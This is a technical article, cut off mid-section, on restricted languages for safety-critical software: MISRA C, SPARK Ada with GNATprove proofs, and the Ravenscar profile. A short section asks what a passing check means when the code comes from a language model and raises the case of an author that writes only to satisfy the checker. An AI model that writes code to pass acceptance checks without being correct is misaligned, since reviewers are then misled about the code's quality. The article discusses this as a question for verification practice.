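# SPARK Ada, MISRA C and the Ravenscar profile: restricted languages for safety-critical software, and what they predict for AI-generated code

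## What is a safety-critical language subset?

A safety-critical language subset is a programming language with some features forbidden, so that tools and reviewers can check programs more thoroughly than the full language allows. Engineers use such subsets for software whose failure could kill people, such as flight controls, railway signalling and engine management. The compiler usually still accepts the whole language, so a company rule or a customer's requirement keeps programmers within the subset, and a separate tool flags code outside it.

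Three restrictions, all dating from before 2000, have been in use long enough to have a track record. SPARK is a subset of the Ada language, designed so that tools can prove properties of programs. MISRA C is a list of rules for C that began in the car industry. The Ravenscar profile limits how an Ada program may run several tasks at once. These restrictions have a new use now that language models also write code.

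### Why C is hard to check

Work on C began at Bell Labs in 1969, and it is still the usual language for embedded systems, the computers built into other machines. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) attributes this to compilers for almost any processor, fast code without hidden overhead, and easy access to the hardware. It traces the language's weaknesses to the same qualities. The C standard often leaves the meaning of a construct open where processors differ, or where compilers already differed when the standards committee met. The most serious kind of gap is undefined behaviour, a program action for which the standard sets no requirement, so the compiler may do anything.

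The software researcher Hatton (2005), in *Language subsetting in an industrial context*, gives a one-line example:

```c
a[i] = ++i;
```

The line raises `i` by one and stores the result in an array, at a position that also depends on `i`. Suppose `i` holds 3. One compiler raises it to 4 and then stores 4 in element 4. Another works out the destination first and stores 4 in element 3. The C standard leaves the behaviour undefined, so both compilers conform to it, as would one that did something else entirely. The line is still legal C, and a compiler may accept it without a warning. Hatton found such a fragment about once in every 7,000 lines of C, a figure from his 1995 book *Safer C*. At that rate, a million lines would contain about 140 of them. The figure is old, and Hatton has a stake in the matter because he published a subset of C that competes with MISRA C.

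The C committee leaves some behaviour undefined because C programmers want fast code. For example, one would expect shifting the 32-bit value 1 left by 32 places to give zero, since its only set bit is shifted out. But Intel's 32-bit processors use only the lowest five bits of the shift count, which limits the time the instruction can take. Those bits are all zero in the number 32, so the processor doesn't shift the value and the result is 1. Requiring zero would force compilers for those chips to add instructions, so the committee left the behaviour undefined.

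Compiler writers make use of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined. *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* (Bagnara, Barr and Hill, 2020) explains that overflow of a signed integer (a result too large for its type) is undefined because the 1999 standard allowed three different representations of negative numbers. A compiler may therefore assume that such an overflow never happens and leave out every check for it. Even a test the programmer wrote, such as "if `x + 1` is smaller than `x`, report an overflow", can be removed from the compiled program, because under that assumption the condition is never true.

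Hatton attributes other gaps to committees that could not agree, ambiguous wording, and matters that nobody thought to cover. Hatton adds that language standards are 300 to 800 pages long and that most programmers never see them. The current C standard has 776 pages (INCITS, 2025). The gaps are also too widespread for a programmer to simply learn which parts of the language to avoid. Hathhorn, Ellison and Rosu (2015), who built a formal model of C to detect undefined programs, report that undefinedness "permeates every aspect" of the 2011 version of the language.

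Testing catches only some undefined behaviour. Programmers can compile C with run-time checkers that report undefined behaviour as it happens, but, as Cuoq and Regehr point out, these tools check only the code that a test executes. They miss a bad shift on a path that no test covers. A program that relies on undefined behaviour may also pass every test with this year's compiler and fail with the next one, even if the source code hasn't changed.

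### What a clean report means

Static analysis is the examination of a program without running it. Because it does not depend on particular test inputs, it can in principle cover every execution. It can also be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a warning about code that has no fault; a false negative is a fault that the tool passes over. (Hatton uses "false positive" more widely, for real breaches of a rule that has no measured connection with failure. His figures need reading with that in mind.)

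An analysis is sound if, within its stated assumptions, it misses no violation of the property it checks. *Industrial Applications of Static Verification* (Chapman, 2016) explains the difference by what an engineer can conclude when a tool reports no faults. A sound tool has then shown that there are no faults of the kind it looks for, while an unsound tool may have missed some.

Some tools are unsound partly because of a theorem by the logician Henry Rice. It shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, a non-trivial question about how programs behave, such as whether a program ever divides by zero. A tool will therefore leave some cases undecided, and its makers have to choose how to handle them. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill describe four options. The makers can suppress these cases, which produces false negatives, or report them as violations, which produces false positives.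 They can also mix the two policies, or report the doubtful cases as a separate class of cautions, which keeps the false alarms apart from the definite violations.

Bug-finding tools tend to suppress doubtful warnings, because their users want each warning to be worth reading and do not much mind what the tool misses. Bagnara and colleagues cite the Clang Static Analyzer, an open-source checker for C, as a project that does everything to avoid false positives and gives little regard to false negatives. Someone who has to show that a fault is absent needs a checker without false negatives, even if it produces more false positives. False positives take time to review, but if the checker can miss faults, engineers must rule those out by some other method.

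Chapman goes further and claims that all general-purpose tools for standard languages without a subset are unsound. He comes from the company that developed SPARK, so this is a sales argument as well as a technical one. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because a tool that warns about every line is sound. It is defensible if limited to tools that people would want to use. Chapman lists five things that engineers want from an analyser: soundness, few false alarms, speed, the ability to work on unfinished programs, and depth in the properties it can check. He says that toolmakers can deliver about three and a half of them for a full language.

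A subset lets analysis tools give more definite answers by removing the constructs that lead to "don't know". For example, MISRA C bans recursion, where a function calls itself directly or through other functions. A tool can check for recursion by drawing a graph of which function calls which and looking for loops. This works until the program calls a function through a pointer, a variable that holds the function's address, because the target may then depend on what happens at run time. A tool that must not miss any recursion has to flag every such call. If the project also forbids calls through pointers, the graph is complete and the tool can give an exact answer, without false positives.

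The restriction also helps human readers. MISRA C forbids a program from reading a local variable before setting it. A powerful analyser might confirm that a program obeys this rule even when the assignments are scattered through nested loops, but a reviewer with a minute to spend on each variable could not. Bagnara and colleagues therefore prefer a cruder test, like the one Java compilers apply, which rejects some correct programs but accepts only those that a person can follow.

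### Three kinds of restriction

SPARK is a subset of Ada designed so that tools can prove that code meets its specification. Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings created the first version at the University of Southampton, with sponsorship from the UK Ministry of Defence, in work dating back to 1987. They started from Ada because the verification tools of the time could not handle C's dependence on pointers. According to Chapman, soundness was the one goal the designers would not compromise. They removed or tightened everything in Ada whose meaning was undefined or left to the compiler, removed features that prevented verification, and added contracts, which are conditions that must hold before or after a piece of code runs. For an integer square root `Y` of `X`, for instance, a contract can require that `Y` squared is at most `X` and that `(Y + 1)` squared is greater than `X`. A tool then tries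 to prove that the code meets the contract for every permitted input.

MISRA C is a list of rules for using C, a language that carmakers were already adopting. It is named after the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, which began as a project in a UK government programme called SafeIT. In November 1994 MISRA published guidelines that asked for "a restricted subset of a standardized structured language". According to MISRA (2023), carmakers were then just moving from assembly language to C for engine management and restraint systems, and Ford and Rover, which were each drawing up their own rules, decided to combine them. Seven authors from five companies wrote the first edition, which appeared in April 1998 with 127 rules. MISRA (2025) lists the edition of March 2025 as the current one. MISRA C bans or limits constructs that experience has shown to be dangerous, but unlike SPARK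 it does not aim for a language in which every program has one provable meaning. A project may depart from most rules if it documents why, and breaking a rule is not always a fault. For example, one rule advises against converting integers to pointers, but a program may have to do this to reach a hardware register at a fixed address.

The Ravenscar profile restricts how Ada programs use concurrency. Ada programs can contain tasks, which run side by side and compete for the processor. Designers of critical systems used to avoid them. The traditional substitute was a single loop that called a series of procedures in a fixed order, which was easy to analyse but awkward to design and hard to change (Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega, 2017, *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile*). Subsets of the 1983 version of Ada excluded tasks because they were considered too unpredictable and inefficient.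 By the 1990s, research on scheduling had made it possible to check in advance whether suitably restricted tasks would meet their deadlines. Participants in a workshop on real-time Ada put those restrictions together in April 1997 at the Ravenscar Hotel in North Yorkshire, as Thornley (1998) reported in an online discussion. The profile is intended to give predictable timing, bounded memory and a small run-time system that an assessor could certify. It doesn't limit the sequential code inside each task, so a project will usually need a second restriction, such as SPARK, for that.

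### Safety standards and integrity levels

Most engineers meet these subsets through a safety standard. Bagnara and colleagues, who sell a MISRA C checker, count four standards among those that mandate or recommend a language subset, though the standards differ in how firmly they do so. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, and ISO 26262 covers such systems in road vehicles. EN 50128 governed railway software in Europe until EN 50716 replaced it. DO-178C sets out what aviation authorities expect of aircraft software.

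Each standard defines integrity levels and requires more rigour where a failure could do more harm. IEC 61508 and the rail standards use safety integrity levels (SIL), of which 4 is the strictest. ISO 26262 has automotive levels (ASIL) from A up to D, the strictest, while aviation has design assurance levels (DAL) from E up to A, the strictest. A single product can contain software at several levels. *The Value of Verification* describes SHOLIS, a system that helps ships to operate helicopters safely. Its developers built any software that could contribute to the loss of an aircraft to SIL 4, and the rest to a standard roughly equivalent to SIL 3. For software, the level describes how much care the developers had to take, not how often the finished program fails.

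### What does a pass tell us about an untrusted author?

In another talk, Chapman considers a supplier who says its code "has been proven to be OK", and asks what the supplier proved and what it assumed in doing so. The answers vary a great deal. *A Retrospective on Constructive Verification* (2008), slides from Praxis High Integrity Systems, which then owned SPARK, ranks the possible results as bases on a baseball field. First base is conformity to a subset or coding standard, which removes "basic dumb mistakes". Second base is the absence of undefined behaviour, and third is type safety, meaning that values stay within their declared ranges. Fourth base is proof that the program does what its particular application requires. No tool can have those requirements built in, because they differ between systems.

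A recurring question in the following sections is what we can conclude when code from an author we do not trust passes a restrictive check. The author might be a careless subcontractor, or a language model whose code must pass an acceptance gate, which is an automatic check done before anyone uses the code. A sound proof that no array index goes out of bounds holds whoever wrote the program, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. A clean MISRA C report is a different kind of evidence, because its value depends partly on the author. Many of the rules guard against constructs that human programmers have tended to misuse or misread, and programmers who take the care to follow them tend to get other things right too. An author who makes different mistakes, or who writes only to satisfy the checker, could follow the same rules and give us much less reason for confidence.

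## How does SPARK prove a program free of run-time errors?

An Ada compiler adds checks to the programs it compiles. Before a program reads an array element, for example, it compares the index with the array's bounds. If the check fails, the program raises an exception, which stops it unless other code handles the exception. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity*, a tutorial from the company that develops the SPARK tools, shows how many run-time errors one short statement can cause:

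```ada
A (I + J) := P / Q;
```

The array index `I + J` can overflow or fall outside the array's bounds. If `Q` is zero, `P / Q` is a division by zero. If `P` is the lowest possible integer and `Q` is -1, the division overflows because the result is one more than the highest integer. The array in the tutorial holds no negative numbers, so storing a negative quotient in it is also an error.

GNATprove, the tool that analyses SPARK code, tries to prove that none of these checks can fail on any input. If it succeeds, developers can leave the checks out of the compiled program. According to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, the checks usually add about 10% to the running time.

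GNATprove first checks that the code is within the SPARK subset, and stops if it isn't. It then traces how data moves through the program, a step AdaCore calls flow analysis. Finally, it turns each run-time check into a logical formula and passes the formulas to automatic provers. Most of the published detail comes from AdaCore's manuals, which are a good source on how the tool works, though AdaCore has an interest in making it look effective.

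### Checking the subset

Two of SPARK's restrictions matter especially for proof. The first is a ban on side effects in expressions. An expression has a side effect if evaluating it also changes a variable, as `++i` does in the C line `a[i] = ++i`. Ada, like C, often lets the compiler choose the order in which to evaluate the parts of an expression, so a proof that assumes one order might be wrong for another compiler. A programmer can still write a function with side effects, but must mark it as such and call it only as the right-hand side of an assignment.

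The second restriction concerns aliasing, where two names refer to the same piece of memory. After the statements `X := 0; Y := 1;`, `X` is still 0 unless `X` and `Y` share memory, in which case `X` is 1. With unrestricted pointers, almost any two names might share memory, so a tool would have to recheck its conclusions about every variable after each assignment. SPARK forbids harmful aliasing between parameters and global variables, and it limits pointers with an ownership rule that gives each piece of memory one owner at a time.

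Code that passes this phase is valid SPARK, but it may still divide by zero or index outside an array.

### Flow analysis

Flow analysis examines the paths through a subprogram (a procedure or function) and ignores variables' values. It is mainly used to find variables that the program may read before setting them. AdaCore's *Flow Analysis* gives the example of a function that searches an array for its largest element. The function compares each element with a variable `Max` but never gives it a starting value, so the first comparison uses whatever was in memory.

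This phase also checks data dependencies. A programmer can state in a contract which global variables a subprogram reads and writes, and which inputs may influence which outputs. Flow analysis reports any mismatch with the code. A security engineer could use it to check that a secret key does not influence a public message.

Because flow analysis ignores values, it produces some false positives. Suppose a program sets a variable only if a flag is true, and later reads the variable only if the same flag is true. The program never reads the variable before setting it, but flow analysis still warns about a path that skips the first branch and takes the second.

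The proof phase relies on these results because it assumes that every variable holds a valid value of its type, which an uninitialised variable might not. GNATprove therefore checks initialisation even when the user asks only for proof, as AdaCore's *How to Run GNATprove* explains.

### Proof obligations: the averaging example

GNATprove creates a proof obligation for every run-time check that Ada requires, including checks that the developer has switched off in the compiled program. It first translates the program into WhyML, a smaller language with simpler types and control flow. Why3, the verification system to which WhyML belongs, then produces the proof obligations. *The GNATprove tool for SPARK and other similar tools* (Jackson and Schanda, 2023) explains that SPARK is so complicated that generating them directly from it would be a huge amount of work.

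The following function should return the average of two numbers, rounded down:

```ada
function Average (A, B : Integer) return Integer
  with Pre => 0 <= A and A <= B
is
begin
   return (A + B) / 2;
end Average;
```

The line that begins with `Pre` is a precondition. Every caller must make sure that it holds, so GNATprove can assume it when it analyses the body. With 32-bit integers, the proof obligation for the addition is:

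```text
For all 32-bit integers A and B:
  if    0 <= A  and  A <= B
  then  -2,147,483,648 <= A + B <= 2,147,483,647
```

This formula is false. If `A` and `B` are both 2,000,000,000, they satisfy the precondition, but their intermediate sum of 4,000,000,000 overflows, even though the average would fit in 32 bits. A tester who tried only small numbers would never see the fault.

The usual fix is to return `A + (B - A) / 2`, where the subtraction and the addition each need an overflow check. Since `A` is at least 0 and at most `B`, the difference `B - A` lies between 0 and `B`, so the subtraction is safe. Adding half of that difference to `A` gives a number between `A` and `B`, so the addition is safe too. The division also needs a check that the divisor isn't zero, which passes because it is always 2.

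The repair depends on the precondition. Without it, a caller could pass -2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, and the subtraction would overflow, although the original formula handles that pair correctly. GNATprove still has to rule out such pairs by proving at each call that the arguments are in order and not negative.

### Why each subprogram needs a contract

GNATprove generally analyses each subprogram separately. At a call, it proves the called subprogram's precondition and assumes its postcondition, without analysing its body. When it analyses the body, it assumes the precondition and proves the postcondition. This keeps proof manageable for large programs and lets a team check a module before anyone has written the modules it calls.

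However, GNATprove cannot use any fact about a called subprogram that its contract leaves out. In one of AdaCore's examples, the procedure `Increment` adds 1 to its parameter but has no postcondition. The caller sets `X` to two below the highest integer, calls `Increment`, and then adds 1 to `X` itself. Nothing overflows, but GNATprove warns that the second addition might, because without a postcondition `X` could be any integer after the call. A postcondition stating that `Increment` raises `X` by 1 would remove the warning. For simple local subprograms without contracts, GNATprove can also avoid the problem by analysing their code as if it were written at the point of the call.

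### Why loops need invariants

Loops cause a similar loss of information. Suppose an array `Reading` holds 1,000 sensor values between 0 and 1,000, and a program adds them up in a variable `Sum` whose type excludes negative numbers:

```ada
Sum := 0;
for I in 1 .. 1000 loop
   Sum := Sum + Reading (I);
   pragma Loop_Invariant (Sum <= 1000 * I);
end loop;
```

The total can't exceed 1,000,000, so the addition never overflows. But GNATprove analyzes a long loop by checking a single pass that stands for any of them. Since the loop changes `Sum`, the only information about `Sum` at the start of that pass would be its type. The prover would therefore have to allow for `Sum` already being 2,147,483,647.

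The loop invariant, a condition that must hold each time the program reaches that line, supplies the missing fact. GNATprove proves it by induction. After the first pass, `Sum` is a single reading, so it is at most 1,000. If `Sum` was at most 1,000 × (`I` - 1) after the previous pass, then one more reading brings it to at most 1,000 × `I`. This bound also shows that the addition is safe, and GNATprove can use it to establish that `Sum` is at most 1,000,000 after the loop. A true but weaker invariant, such as `Sum >= 0`, would not be enough.

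Programmers now write fewer of these annotations because GNATprove can treat some short loops as a sequence of separate passes and infers some of what a loop leaves unchanged. Moy's *Boundaries of Formal Program Verification* compares two versions of a proof for Skein, a cryptographic hash function. The SPARK 2005 version needed 43 conditions in loop invariants and 23 manual proofs, while the later version needed one condition and no manual proofs. Moy works for AdaCore and picked the example, so other programs may show a smaller improvement.

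### What an unproved obligation means

GNATprove can use three automatic provers, cvc5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo, and only one of them needs to succeed. At the lowest effort setting, it gives cvc5 one second per formula. At the highest, it uses all three and gives each up to 60 seconds. A slower computer may fail to finish a proof that a faster one completed, so AdaCore recommends limiting the number of reasoning steps when other people need to reproduce the result.

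AdaCore states that the provers typically settle 95% to 98% of run-time checks automatically, but does not say which projects this is based on. In the sample report in AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, the provers settled 458 of 474 run-time checks, or 97%, and engineers justified the other 16 by hand.

When the provers fail, the program may or may not have a bug. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* lists six possible causes:

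- the code is wrong;
- the contract or other assertion is wrong;
- a contract or loop invariant leaves out something the proof needs;
- GNATprove's model of the language can't represent the relevant behaviour;
- the prover ran out of time;
- the prover isn't capable of finding the proof.

The code in the first version of `Average` is wrong. AdaCore's tutorial illustrates an incomplete specification with a procedure that increases a number up to a limit `C`, which starts at 100. GNATprove can't prove the postcondition, and it reports a counterexample in which `C` is 0. The programmer never meant `C` to change, but `C` is a variable and nothing in the program prevents it from changing. Once the programmer declares `C` constant, the proof succeeds.

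The tutorial also includes a proof that fails because of the provers' limitations. A function computes the greatest common divisor of `A` and `B` by repeated subtraction. The provers verify that the result divides both `A - B` and `B`, but they can't conclude that it divides `A`, which is the sum of the two. Neither a one-minute time limit nor a change of prover helped. Provers handle multiplication, division, remainders and floating-point arithmetic poorly. No future prover will eliminate such failures, because no algorithm can decide every formula in the logic that GNATprove uses.

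GNATprove gives some help in telling these cases apart. It tests its counterexamples and can raise the severity of a warning when one reveals a problem in the code or the contracts. *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* (2021) describes how, when a condition has several parts, the tool reports the smallest part it could not prove. GNATprove also distinguishes provers that ran out of time from provers that gave up, because more time won't help a prover that gave up. An engineer can then add intermediate assertions, write part of the proof by hand, or review the check and record a justification.

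When GNATprove analyzes a check, it assumes that all earlier checks on the same path succeeded. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* illustrates this with the same assertion written twice in a row. GNATprove may fail to prove the first and still report the second as proved, because any execution that reaches the second has already passed the first. If a report shows 99 of 100 checks proved, many of the 99 may therefore hold only if the remaining one does.

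Anyone who uses GNATprove as an acceptance gate also needs to change a default setting. GNATprove normally returns exit status zero, which signals success, even if some checks remain unproved. A script that reads only the exit status would therefore accept the faulty version of `Average`. The `--checks-as-errors=on` option makes GNATprove return a failure status when checks remain unproved.

### From no crashes to correct results

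A program can be free of run-time errors and still not do its job. If the body of `Average` were `return 0;`, it could not overflow, and GNATprove would accept it. To rule this out, the programmer must add a postcondition. The postcondition could require the result to lie between `A` and `B`, but a function that always returned `A` would still pass.

The obvious full specification is that the result equals `(A + B) / 2`. This brings the original overflow back, now inside the contract. Ada contracts can run as ordinary code, so GNATprove also has to prove that evaluating them causes no run-time error. AdaCore's *Introduction* to the SPARK reference manual discusses a very similar contract containing `(Y + Z) / 100`. One of its solutions is to do the arithmetic with integers of unlimited size:

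```ada
Post => To_Big_Integer (Average'Result) =
          (To_Big_Integer (A) + To_Big_Integer (B)) / 2
```

The prover now has to show that `A + (B - A) / 2` and `(A + B) / 2` always agree, including when they round. They agree because `B - A` and `A + B` are either both even or both odd, and when they are odd, both expressions round down by one half. This proof has to establish the exact result, whereas the overflow proof needed only upper and lower bounds.

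AdaCore divides the possible results into five assurance levels, each of which includes those below it. The last column applies them to `Average`.

| Level | What it guarantees | What could still be wrong with `Average` |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code uses only features that SPARK allows | `A + B` may overflow |
| Bronze | No reads of unset variables, no unintended access to global variables, no harmful aliasing between parameters and global variables | `A + B` may overflow |
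| Silver | No run-time errors, except running out of memory | It may always return 0 |
| Gold | Selected safety or security properties hold | If the property is "the result lies between `A` and `B`", it may always return `A` |
| Platinum | The code meets contracts that cover all its functional requirements | The requirements themselves may be wrong |

AdaCore recommends bronze for as much of the code as possible and silver as the default target for critical software. It reserves gold for code with specific key properties to protect, and says that projects rarely reach platinum because of the cost. Silver and gold use the same GNATprove command but differ in what the contracts specify, so a supplier's claim to have reached gold is hard to judge without reading the contracts.

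### What a clean proof assumes

Even a complete proof depends on assumptions that GNATprove does not check. AdaCore lists 17 for any SPARK program and another 18 for programs that are only partly in SPARK.

The most basic assumption is that the specification is right. GNATprove can't check whether an average should round down or up. A contract can also contradict itself. If a precondition requires `X > 5 and X < 5`, no input satisfies it, and the prover can derive anything about the body, including that faulty code is correct. GNATprove doesn't look for such contradictions by default, and AdaCore does not guarantee that the option that finds some of them finds them all. Analysing the callers gives some protection, because no call that can run could satisfy an impossible precondition.

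Contracts on code that GNATprove hasn't analysed must also be true. Suppose the sensor readings in the earlier loop came from a C function whose Ada declaration specifies a result from 0 to 1,000. If the C function returns -1 when a sensor fails, the proof about `Sum` no longer applies. GNATprove would not detect the error, because it assumes the declaration is correct. Proofs about analysed code may also not apply when unanalysed code calls it, because GNATprove hasn't checked that those calls meet its preconditions.

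A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the hardware executes it correctly. GNATprove needs the right settings for the target machine too. The type `Long_Integer` has 64 bits on many desktop computers but 32 bits in AdaCore's sample settings for a PowerPC 750 board. If an engineer analysed a program with the desktop settings and ran it on that board, an addition that GNATprove had proved safe could overflow. GNATprove doesn't check whether a program will run out of memory, so engineers have to calculate the necessary stack and heap sizes by other means.

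The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a SPARK development process, and its *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions*, based on AdaCore's list as of May 2024, matches each of these assumptions to a step in that process. For instance, the process bans floating-point arithmetic, so the code can't depend on how the processor rounds. The compiler and GNATprove take their settings from the same project file, which keeps them consistent, and separate steps check stack use. NVIDIA relies on peer review for contracts on Ada code outside SPARK, and leaves contracts on code in other languages to the software's architects. In both cases, the proof depends on people checking those contracts correctly.

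## How did SPARK come to accept more of Ada?

The first version of SPARK had no tasks, exceptions, pointers or generic units (templates that a programmer fills in with particular types). The current version accepts all four in restricted forms. The designers usually added a feature once someone had found a way to analyse it, but in 2014 they also changed their view of what a subset should leave out.

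### From Pascal to SPARK 2005

The Southampton group's first toolset, SPADE (Southampton Program Analysis Development Environment), analysed a subset of Pascal. The group considered Modula-2, Ada and C for SPADE's successor and chose Ada. According to IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019), SPARK stands for "SPADE Ada Kernel", and the R may come from "ratiocinate".

The early language relied mainly on flow analysis, for which Bergeretti and Carré published a method in 1985. Every SPARK program had to pass this analysis, while proof was optional (ISO/IEC WG 23, *Draft language-specific annex for SPARK*, 2010).

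SPARK 83, named after the 1983 version of Ada, kept packages, private types and functions that return structured values. Besides the four features above, it dropped goto statements, default parameter values and several kinds of shorthand. HOPL's *SPARK*, an entry in an online catalogue of programming languages, quotes this list of exclusions from SPARK's design philosophy. Some of these bans had little to do with proof. For example, a tool can easily fill in a default parameter value, but a reader may not notice that a call uses one.

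SPARK 95 was based on the next version of Ada and later gained concurrency. Dobbing's *High-Integrity Ravenscar Using SPARK* says the original language excluded tasks because of weaknesses in Ada's tasking model, and the restrictions of the Ravenscar profile made it possible to add them. SPARK 2005 moved to another revision of Ada but remained as strict. According to the 2010 ISO/IEC draft, SPARK still forbade pointers, generics and array slices. It allowed one type to extend another, but not dynamic dispatch, where the program chooses at run time which version of a subprogram to call. It also banned overloading, so a name could refer to only one thing.

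### The change of policy in 2014

SPARK deterred users when it accepted only a small part of Ada. Moy says its many restrictions on program structure and control flow made it "very hard to show value to new users before commitment". A team had to bring its code into the subset before the tools could produce useful results. It also had to write substitute specification files wherever the program interfaced with a library, the hardware or the operating system. Moy considers this conversion impossible for a large existing Ada program.

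SPARK 2014 starts with all of Ada and excludes only what would prevent analysis. AdaCore's *SPARK Reference Manual* requires SPARK to cover the largest subset of Ada "to which it is currently practical to apply automatic formal ...". Developers mark which parts of a program are in SPARK, and no part is by default, so a team can begin with a single package. Projects can enforce stricter style rules with a separate tool, such as AdaCore's GNATcheck. A reviewer can therefore infer less from conformity to the subset than in 2005, since a SPARK program may now use the same name for several subprograms unless the project forbids it.

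Moy writes in *Did SPARK 2014 Rethink Formal Methods?* that work on the new version began in 2010. The team built the analyser on the front end of the GNAT compiler, which reads Ada source code and works out its types. This let SPARK accept generics and arrays whose size depends on values known only at run time.

Automatic provers had also improved. Grazebrook (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, quotes a paper by Chapman and Schanda, who had both worked on SPARK. They re-ran the proofs for SHOLIS, the 1990s system for ship-based helicopters. The original run took weeks and left 2,200 proof obligations unproved. The new run, on a quad-core computer from around 2013, took about 11 minutes and left 440. Some of the speedup must come from the newer computer.

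### From comments to executable contracts

The redesign also replaced SPARK's way of writing contracts. In SPARK 2005, a contract was a specially marked comment:

```ada
procedure Increment (X : in out Integer);
--# derives X from X;
--# pre  X < Integer'Last;
--# post X = X~ + 1;
```

SPARK 2014 uses the contracts that Ada itself gained in 2012:

```ada
procedure Increment (X : in out Integer)
  with Pre  => X < Integer'Last,
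       Post => X = X'Old + 1;
```

Both postconditions require `X` to end up one higher than it started. The first contract is written in comments, so an Ada compiler ignores it. Only the SPARK tools read it, and they treat it as mathematics, so the addition cannot overflow. The compiler checks the second contract like any other code, and developers can run it during tests. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, an article by members of the SPARK team, traces the choice to make contracts executable to research on a Java checker, which found that contracts with a purely mathematical meaning confused programmers. The drawback is that a contract can now fail with a run-time error, as the first specification of `Average` did.

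Executable contracts help when a team proves part of a program and tests the rest. If tested code calls proved code, a test can check the precondition the proof assumed. If proved code calls tested code, a test can check the postcondition, but it won't detect changes to variables the postcondition doesn't mention. AdaCore says that when an assertion fails in a test, the assertion is wrong as often as the code, but gives no figures.

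The new version of `Increment` doesn't need the `derives` line, because GNATprove can work out such dependencies from the code. Moy counts 41 non-trivial contracts of this kind in the SPARK 2005 version of the Skein hash function and one in the later version.

### What has SPARK added since 2014?

The first release of SPARK 2014 lacked some features that the older language already had, including tasks. Release notes and announcements date most of the later additions:

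- Concurrency returned in 2016, again under the Ravenscar profile. AdaCore's announcement, which Grasland quotes in a newsgroup post, also lists type predicates, conditions that every value of a type must satisfy.
- Release 17 added type invariants, which the package that defines a type may break temporarily while it updates a value. AdaCore's *SPARK 17 Release Notes* describe limits on them that keep the analysis reliable.
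- Object orientation was part of the language by July 2018, when Moy listed it. To make dynamic dispatch safe, GNATprove checks that a replacement subprogram accepts every input the original accepts and delivers everything the original promises.
- Pointers appeared in a 2019 preview and then in release 20.
- Release 24 let procedures pass exceptions to their callers and let callers handle them.

Until release 24, a SPARK program could contain a statement that raised an exception, but GNATprove had to prove that the program never reached it. This restriction worked badly with Ada's standard library, which uses exceptions to report problems, including some that a precondition can hardly rule out, such as a failed file operation. As AdaCore's *SPARK 24 Release Notes* explain, a procedure can now list the exceptions it may raise and state what will be true after each one. Ordinary functions still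 can't pass on exceptions.

Besides its limits on pointers, side effects and aliasing, the current reference manual names these main restrictions:

- A goto statement must not jump backwards.
- Programs must not use controlled types, for which Ada automatically runs the programmer's own code when it creates, copies or destroys an object.
- Programs may use tasks only under the Ravenscar profile or its less strict relative, Jorvik.

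The manual's introduction also says that programs can't raise or handle exceptions, but this contradicts the release 24 notes and appears to be out of date.

### Why two names for one object break a proof

SPARK excluded pointers for about thirty years. Ada programs need them less than C programs do, because Ada can pass large arrays and records to subprograms without them. The following program, adapted from *Safe Dynamic Memory Management in Ada and SPARK* by Maalej, Taft and Moy, shows the difficulty with pointers. `P.all` means the integer that `P` points to.

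```ada
procedure Add_One (P, Q : Int_Ptr)
  with Post => P.all = P.all'Old + 1
           and Q.all = Q.all'Old + 1
is
begin
   P.all := P.all + 1;
   Q.all := Q.all + 1;
end Add_One;
```

If a tool assumes that changing `P.all` leaves `Q.all` unchanged, it will prove the postcondition. Suppose `X` points to an integer holding 1, and the program calls `Add_One (X, X)`. The tool then uses the postcondition to prove, wrongly, that the integer is now 2. It is 3, because both statements incremented the same integer.

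Some verification tools for other languages avoid this by modelling the computer's memory, so the prover must account for pointers that may lead to the same place. Claire Dross, who works on SPARK at AdaCore, feared that this approach would require so many annotations that nobody would use the tool. In AdaCore's *Using Pointers in SPARK* (2019), she recalls thinking that SPARK would never include pointers. She changed her mind after seeing the languages ParaSail and Rust, whose ownership rules prevent harmful aliasing.

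Under SPARK's version of these rules, either one name can change an object or several names can read it, but never both at once. A program can hand over access in three ways. The first is moving, which is what happens in an ordinary assignment between pointers:

```ada
Y := X;                      --  Y now owns the integer
Y.all := 11;                 --  allowed
pragma Assert (X.all = 11);  --  rejected
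```

The assertion would be true if the program ran, but GNATprove rejects it because `X` no longer has permission to read the integer. The program can use `X` again after assigning it a new pointer.

Borrowing transfers ownership for a limited time. The program can use the object only through the borrower until the borrower ceases to exist, when the original owner regains access. Observing lets the program read the object through its original name and one or more others, but the program can't change the object until the observers cease to exist. The call `Add_One (X, X)` is illegal because it would have to lend the same object to both parameters.

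The rules also reject some harmless programs. Dross describes a dictionary stored as an array of pointers to words. To replace a word, a programmer would naturally save the old pointer, store the new one and free the old word. But the ownership check ignores the values of array indexes, so after the program moves one element out of the array, GNATprove can't detect that it has put another in its place. GNATprove then rejects all further reads of the array until the program assigns the whole array again. Dross had to write a separate procedure that borrows the element and swaps the two pointers.

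### Proving a loop over a linked list

In a linked list, each cell holds some data and a pointer to the next cell. A loop that sets every element to zero normally uses a second pointer, `Y`, which starts at the head of the list, `X`, and steps forward. If each assignment to `Y` were a move, the program would lose the list one cell at a time. Early ownership rules for SPARK by Jaloyan, Moy and Paskevich allowed borrowing only during a procedure call. Maalej and colleagues report that under those rules a program could not traverse a linked structure even to read it. Their own rules let a local variable borrow the list and step forward, as long as it only goes deeper into the part it has borrowed.

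GNATprove must then work out how changes made through `Y` affect `X`. Dross and Kanig (2020), in *Recursive Data Structures in SPARK*, use a formula that describes `X` in terms of the value `Y` will have when the borrowing ends. Suppose the list is 1, 2, 3, 4. At first, the formula equates `X` with `Y`. After `Y` moves forward two cells, the formula describes `X` as 1, 2, followed by the contents of `Y`. If the program writes 42 through `Y`, the formula stays the same. When the borrowing ends, `Y` contains 42 and 4, so `X` is 1, 2, 42, 4.

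In a loop, `Y` moves forward an unknown number of times, so the programmer has to describe this relation in the loop invariant. Dross and Kanig call such a statement a pledge, a term they take from a proof tool for Rust. In the later notation used below, `At_End` refers to the value that a list will have when the borrowing ends:

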